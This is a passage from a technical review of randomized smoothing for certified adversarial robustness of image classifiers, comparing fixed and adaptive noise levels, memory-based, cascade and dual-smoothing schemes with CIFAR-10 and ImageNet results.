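A very large r creates the opposite problem. The certificate guarantees that the predicted label will stay the same, but within a large enough radius the correct label may change. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) built such cases from MNIST digits. For each digit, they found the closest image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within a fixed limit. They then asked people to label the altered images.

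With a limit of 0.4 per pixel, people changed their label for 37% of the automatically made images and 88% of the ones made by hand. A model with a certified accuracy of 87% at that limit agreed with the human labels on 60% of the automatic images and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates were valid, but the model was provably keeping labels that had become wrong. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), concludes that researchers should set their radii carefully.

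The distance between inputs with different true labels sets an upper limit for r. If two such inputs are a distance D apart, their midpoint is D/2 from each. For any r above D/2, no classifier can be correct and robust at r on both inputs, because the midpoint would need two labels. A developer can therefore search the data for close pairs with different labels and be wary of any r above half their distance.

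Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch and a version with a pineapple in place of the bird. The L2 distance between the two is 19, so r should be at most 9.5 for this pair, assuming their distances use the usual scale and image size. Radii of 0.5 to 3.0 are well below that, but converting 8/255 to L2 gave 12.2, which is too large. No change of eight levels per pixel could turn the goldfinch into a pineapple, but the converted L2 ball contains many images that the original threat model excludes. For large images, the conversion can therefore require a certificate that no correct classifier could provide.

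Any single r will be too small for some inputs and too large for others, and a different distance measure would not fully solve this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer than other inputs is as hard as classifying perfectly, because one could then classify each input by its nearest neighbour.

### A radius as a checkable requirement

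The best argument for a fixed radius is that other people can check the results. A buyer could require that a classifier correctly certify at least 45% of a named ImageNet test set at r = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, images of 224 × 224, 100,000 noisy copies of each image and α = 0.001. Anyone with the model can repeat the test, and the result does not depend on the tester's skill at designing attacks. Fixing r beforehand also stops the seller from picking a radius at which its model beats its competitors.

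Gilmer and colleagues want well-defined, clearly stated threat models, and they accept norm bounds that come with a realistic reason. They cite spam detection work that limits how many features the attacker changes and justifies the limit. The intrusion study's budget would be easier to defend if it counted switched flags separately instead of treating each as a small continuous change.

As Carlini and colleagues argued, a system that fails against small norm-bounded attacks will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. A successful attack within r is therefore good evidence against a system, while a missing certificate is weaker evidence because the proof may be too conservative. Passing the requirement shows that the system resists one precisely defined kind of attack. A video-matching service would still need to test its classifier on cropped and re-filmed streams, and those results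 may matter more to its choice of σ than another percentage point of certified accuracy.

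## Can one system use several noise levels?

The σ that gives the largest certified radius differs from input to input. Kung and Chen (2024), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing Using Quasiconcave Optimization*, searched for it separately on each CIFAR-10 image, using a network trained with σ = 0.5. The best value averaged 0.36 for cats and deer and 0.84 for cars.

Even when r is known, a single σ can fail to certify images that another σ would certify. Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 gives some images a certificate at r = 0.5 but removes the certificates of others. A system that chose σ for each image could certify both groups.

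For 97–98% of the CIFAR-10 images that Kung and Chen tested, and over 90% of the ImageNet images, the certified radius rises with σ to a single peak and then falls. Such a curve is called quasiconcave, and a binary search can find its peak. The search measures the radius slightly above and below the middle of a range of σ, keeps the half where the radius is larger, and repeats. Six rounds locate the best σ to within 0.006 and add about 7% to the time for an ordinary certificate. With this search, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at r = 0.5 rose from 41% to 54%.

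### Why the standard certificate fails

These certificates don't cover a system that repeats the search for σ on every query. The radius formula assumes the same σ at the original input and at every perturbed version of it, but a new search may give the perturbed input a different σ and, as a result, a different label. Each image's certificate applies to a classifier that uses that image's σ for every input, not to the deployed system.

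Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) give a counterexample in two dimensions. The base classifier returns class 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), nearly all noisy copies miss the circle, so the certified radius keeps growing with σ. At σ = 20, class 0 gets over 99.99% of the vote and the formula gives a radius of about 77. The origin is only 50 away, so it lies inside this supposedly certified ball. But at the origin, a search over σ that starts at 0.25 moves towards even less noise, and class 1 gets practically every vote, so the label there is different.

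The result also depends on the starting noise level. If the search at the origin starts with so much noise that class 0 already leads, it keeps increasing the noise and returns the wrong label with a very large radius.

The system could keep the certificate valid by changing σ only slightly between neighbouring inputs, but in high dimensions the permitted change is tiny. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical L2 norm of 27.7, and the norm falls below 26.6 less than once in a thousand draws. With σ = 0.475, it falls below 26.6 about 80% of the time. A base classifier could return class A for points more than 26.6 from the input and class B for points closer in. Class A would then have a vote share above 99.9% at σ = 0.5 but lose the vote at σ = 0.475 on the same input.

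Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a general limit. Suppose an input with d coordinates uses σ₀ and a neighbour uses a smaller σ₁. The vote share at the input cannot certify the neighbour, however close it is, if

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p_A)/d))

At a vote share of 99.9%, a neighbour that uses less noise needs a σ at least 0.951 times the original for CIFAR-10 and 0.993 times for 224 × 224 ImageNet images. A similar limit applies when the neighbour uses more noise, and neighbours farther away need a σ even closer to the original. These limits rule out a jump in σ from 0.25 to 0.5.

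Súkeník and colleagues also built a valid scheme within these limits. It lets σ change by only 1% or 2% per unit of L2 distance and uses more noise for images far from their nearest training images. On CIFAR-10, the scheme did better than a constant σ at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25 but generally worse at 0.5, and clean accuracy did not change significantly.

### Remembering earlier inputs

*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* keeps the search for each input and adds a memory of every earlier input, its label and its certified ball. If a new input falls inside an old ball but gets a different label, the system returns the old label and shrinks the new ball to fit inside the old one. If the new input lies outside the old ball but the two balls overlap and the labels differ, the system shrinks the new ball until they no longer overlap. The certificates in memory therefore never contradict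 each other.

With plain noise-trained networks, this raised certified accuracy at r = 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet, compared with the best fixed σ.

According to the paper, the results can depend on the order of the queries. This is a serious weakness under attack. If an attacker sends a perturbed image before anyone has sent the original, the memory contains nothing nearby, so the system labels the perturbed image using whatever σ the search picks. If that label is wrong, the memory keeps it, and the original may later get the same wrong label. A certificate computed on the original during testing doesn't prevent this, because it takes effect only once the original is in the memory.

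Súkeník and colleagues also point out that restarting the system with an empty memory cancels its earlier guarantees, and that two phones with separate memories can give different labels to inputs inside the same certified ball.

*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* reports that its tests never found overlapping certified balls with different labels. This is weak evidence that the certificates are valid, because test images lie far apart. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that there would probably be no overlaps even if every CIFAR-10 test image had a radius of 4 or 5. A method that declared a radius of 4 for every image would then pass the same check and outperform every real method.

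Kung and Chen also suggest this memory for their own search. They note that without it, a deployed system may need one constant σ, which would remove most of the benefit of searching.

### A cascade of fixed noise levels

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) describes a system that needs neither the search nor the memory. The system tries a short list of noise levels, starting with the highest. At each level, it returns a label if one class has more than half of the vote, moves to a lower level if no class does, and abstains if the samples leave it unclear whether any class does.

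An attack can change the answer either by overturning the vote at the level that answered, or by giving another class a majority at a higher level, where the system looks first. The certified radius has to rule out both:

R = min(σ_k · Φ⁻¹(p_A), σ_j · Φ⁻¹(1 − p_B))

Here σ_k is the noise level whose prediction the cascade returns, and the second term is the smallest value over all higher levels σ_j and all other classes B. For example, suppose "dog" leads with 40% at σ = 1.0, which is not a majority, and "cat" then gets 90% at σ = 0.5. The ordinary radius for "cat" is 0.64. But an attack of norm 0.25 could raise "dog" to half the vote at σ = 1.0, so the cascade certifies only 0.25.

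Whenever the highest level finds a majority, the cascade returns the same label and radius as that level would alone. Apart from sampling error and any stricter allowance for failure, a cascade therefore certifies at least as many inputs at every r as its highest level. Jeong and Shin report these CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, with a finetuned diffusion denoiser and 10,000 noisy copies:

| Noise levels | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
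|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90.3 | 61.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75.1 | 53.3 | 32.5 | 15.3 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 52.6 | 36.7 | 24.9 | 16.1 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of 0.25 and 0.5 | 85.1 | 53.3 | 32.9 | 14.9 | 0 |
| Cascade of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 79.6 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 | 8.8 |

At r = 1.0, the two-level cascade matches the certified accuracy of σ = 0.5 and has ten points higher clean accuracy. At r = 2.0, the three-level cascade matches the certified accuracy of σ = 1.0 and has 27 points higher clean accuracy. This can change which system is best under the weighted rule described earlier. At r = 1.0, σ = 0.5 beats σ = 0.25 only if more than 32% of inputs are attacks, while the two-level cascade does so once attacks exceed 14%.

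The highest noise level still has to suit the attack radius r. At r = 0.5, the three-level cascade's certified accuracy is 21 points lower than that of σ = 0.25 alone, because the cascade accepts a prediction with a bare majority at σ = 1.0 even when σ = 0.25 would give a much larger radius.

The lower levels rarely add certificates. The two-level cascade can certify an answer from σ = 0.25 at r = 0.5 only if, at σ = 0.5, the correct class lacks a majority and no other class has more than 16% of the vote. The lower levels mainly add labels that an attacker may be able to change, and some of those labels are wrong even without an attack. Without finetuning, moving from σ = 1.0 alone to three levels raised correct labels from 48.6% to 80.5% and cut abstentions from 43.8% to 5.0%, but also raised wrong labels from 7.6% to 14.5%.

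A system that sends abstentions to a competent reviewer may therefore do better with one noise level. Accepting only predictions certified at radius r would also remove most of the benefit of using several levels, since it would reject nearly all the extra labels.

Using the unsmoothed classifier whenever smoothing abstains is simpler and achieves much of the same gain. Jeong and Shin also tested this with the finetuned denoiser, and accuracy on clean images was 83.3% for σ = 1.0 alone and 90.1% for the three-level cascade.

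### Letting a second model choose the noise

In Dual Randomized Smoothing, which Sun and colleagues introduced in December 2025, a second smoothed model, the estimator, chooses σ. It labels each noisy copy of the input with one of the permitted noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, and the majority label becomes σ. The classifier then takes its own vote using noise at that level.

The choice of σ is itself a smoothed prediction, so it has a certified radius too. The theorem says that if

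- the estimator chooses the same σ everywhere within distance R_σ of the input, and
- the classifier, using that σ, has a certified radius of R_c at the input,

then the final label stays the same within the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Inside that distance, the system behaves exactly like one with a fixed σ. The proof uses the Lipschitz property of the vote and makes no assumption about which σ the estimator chooses farther away, so the limit that Súkeník and colleagues found does not apply. The guarantee also needs no memory and does not depend on the order of the queries.

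Each certificate is allowed a failure probability of α/2, so the chance that at least one fails is at most α, even if the two failures are related. With 99% of 100,000 votes at σ = 1.0, halving α shrinks the radius only from 2.290 to 2.288.

The larger drawback is that an input has to pass two tests. Suppose the estimator, using noise of σ = 1.0, chooses σ = 0.5 with 80% of its vote. This choice is certified only up to 0.84. If the classifier's vote share at σ = 0.5 is 98%, its own radius is 1.03, but the final radius is the smaller of the two, 0.84. The dual system therefore fails to certify this input at r = 1.0, although a fixed σ of 0.5 would have certified it.

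Certification with 10,000 copies took 22.58 seconds per CIFAR-10 input, 60% longer than the 14.07 seconds for ordinary smoothing. The cascade averaged 20.21 seconds, but an input that went through all three levels took 42.21 seconds. Training the dual system took about 19.5 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, just finding the best σ for each training image took about 5,400 GPU-hours in total.

### Does the choice help when r is known?

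Sun and colleagues report that their system certifies 15.6% more CIFAR-10 images than the cascade at r = 0.5, and 20.0% more at r = 0.75. These relative gains each equal about six percentage points. But a developer who knows r can also use the best fixed σ for that radius. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Both adaptive systems choose σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

| System | Finetuning | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.25 | r = 1.75 | r = 2.0 |
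|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed σ for each r | none | **57.0** | **38.2** | **19.5** | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Dual | none | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Cascade | denoiser | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Dual | classifier | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | **8.8** | **6.7** |

The finetuned dual system trails the best fixed σ at r = 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25, although the fixed classifiers had no finetuning. It leads at 1.75 and 2.0, but that lead must come from finetuning rather than from its choice of σ. Both radii are above the sampling cap for σ = 0.5, so only inputs assigned σ = 1.0 can be certified there. A fixed σ of 1.0 with the same finetuned classifier would certify all of those inputs and perhaps more. When neither system is finetuned, the best fixed σ does better at all five radii.

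On ImageNet, where the adaptive systems choose between 0.5 and 1.0, the best fixed σ beats the dual system at every radius, with or without finetuning:

| System | Finetuning | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed σ for each r | none | **64.4** | **52.4** | **34.8** | 24.0 |
| Dual | none | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Cascade | denoiser | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | **25.2** |
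| Dual | classifier | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Part of the problem may be the estimator's training target. Sun and colleagues train it to prefer the σ with the largest certified radius. Like average certified radius, this target rewards radius beyond r. A developer with a fixed r could instead train the estimator to pick any σ whose certified radius is at least r. That choice may be easier to make consistently, which might close some of the gap.

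Offering fewer noise levels also helps. With only σ = 0.25 and 0.5 and no finetuning, the dual system certified 25.9% of CIFAR-10 images at r = 1.0, up from 19.9% with three levels. A fixed σ of 0.5 certified more, at 28.6%, but the two-level system had higher clean accuracy (78.4% versus 73.5%). Under the weighted rule, the two-level system beats both fixed levels if between 24% and 65% of inputs are attacks. Adding a fourth level, σ = 0.75, made the three-level system worse at every radius tested.

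### When several noise levels are worth having

If r is known and only certified accuracy at r matters, these results favour a fixed σ. Several levels make more sense when the best σ for r makes clean accuracy unacceptably low. A cascade with that σ as its highest level can recover much of the lost clean accuracy, if the system is allowed to return labels without a certificate. The cascade helps most at large radii. At r = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best fixed level, σ = 0.25, already gives 90% clean accuracy with the finetuned denoiser, so there is little to recover.

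Several levels can also help when r is uncertain over a wide range. Suppose r on ImageNet is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.0. Average certified accuracy is 32% with σ = 0.5, 36% with σ = 1.0, 39% with the finetuned dual system and 41% with the cascade. Both adaptive systems also do better on clean inputs, where their accuracy is about 18 points higher than with σ = 1.0. But if r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.0, σ = 0.5 is best, with an average of 58% against 54% for the dual system and 48% for the cascade.

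Only the adaptive systems were finetuned in these comparisons, so their real advantage over a fixed noise level is probably smaller than measured. A developer considering either adaptive system should first finetune a model at the best fixed level in the same way and test it on the same images.
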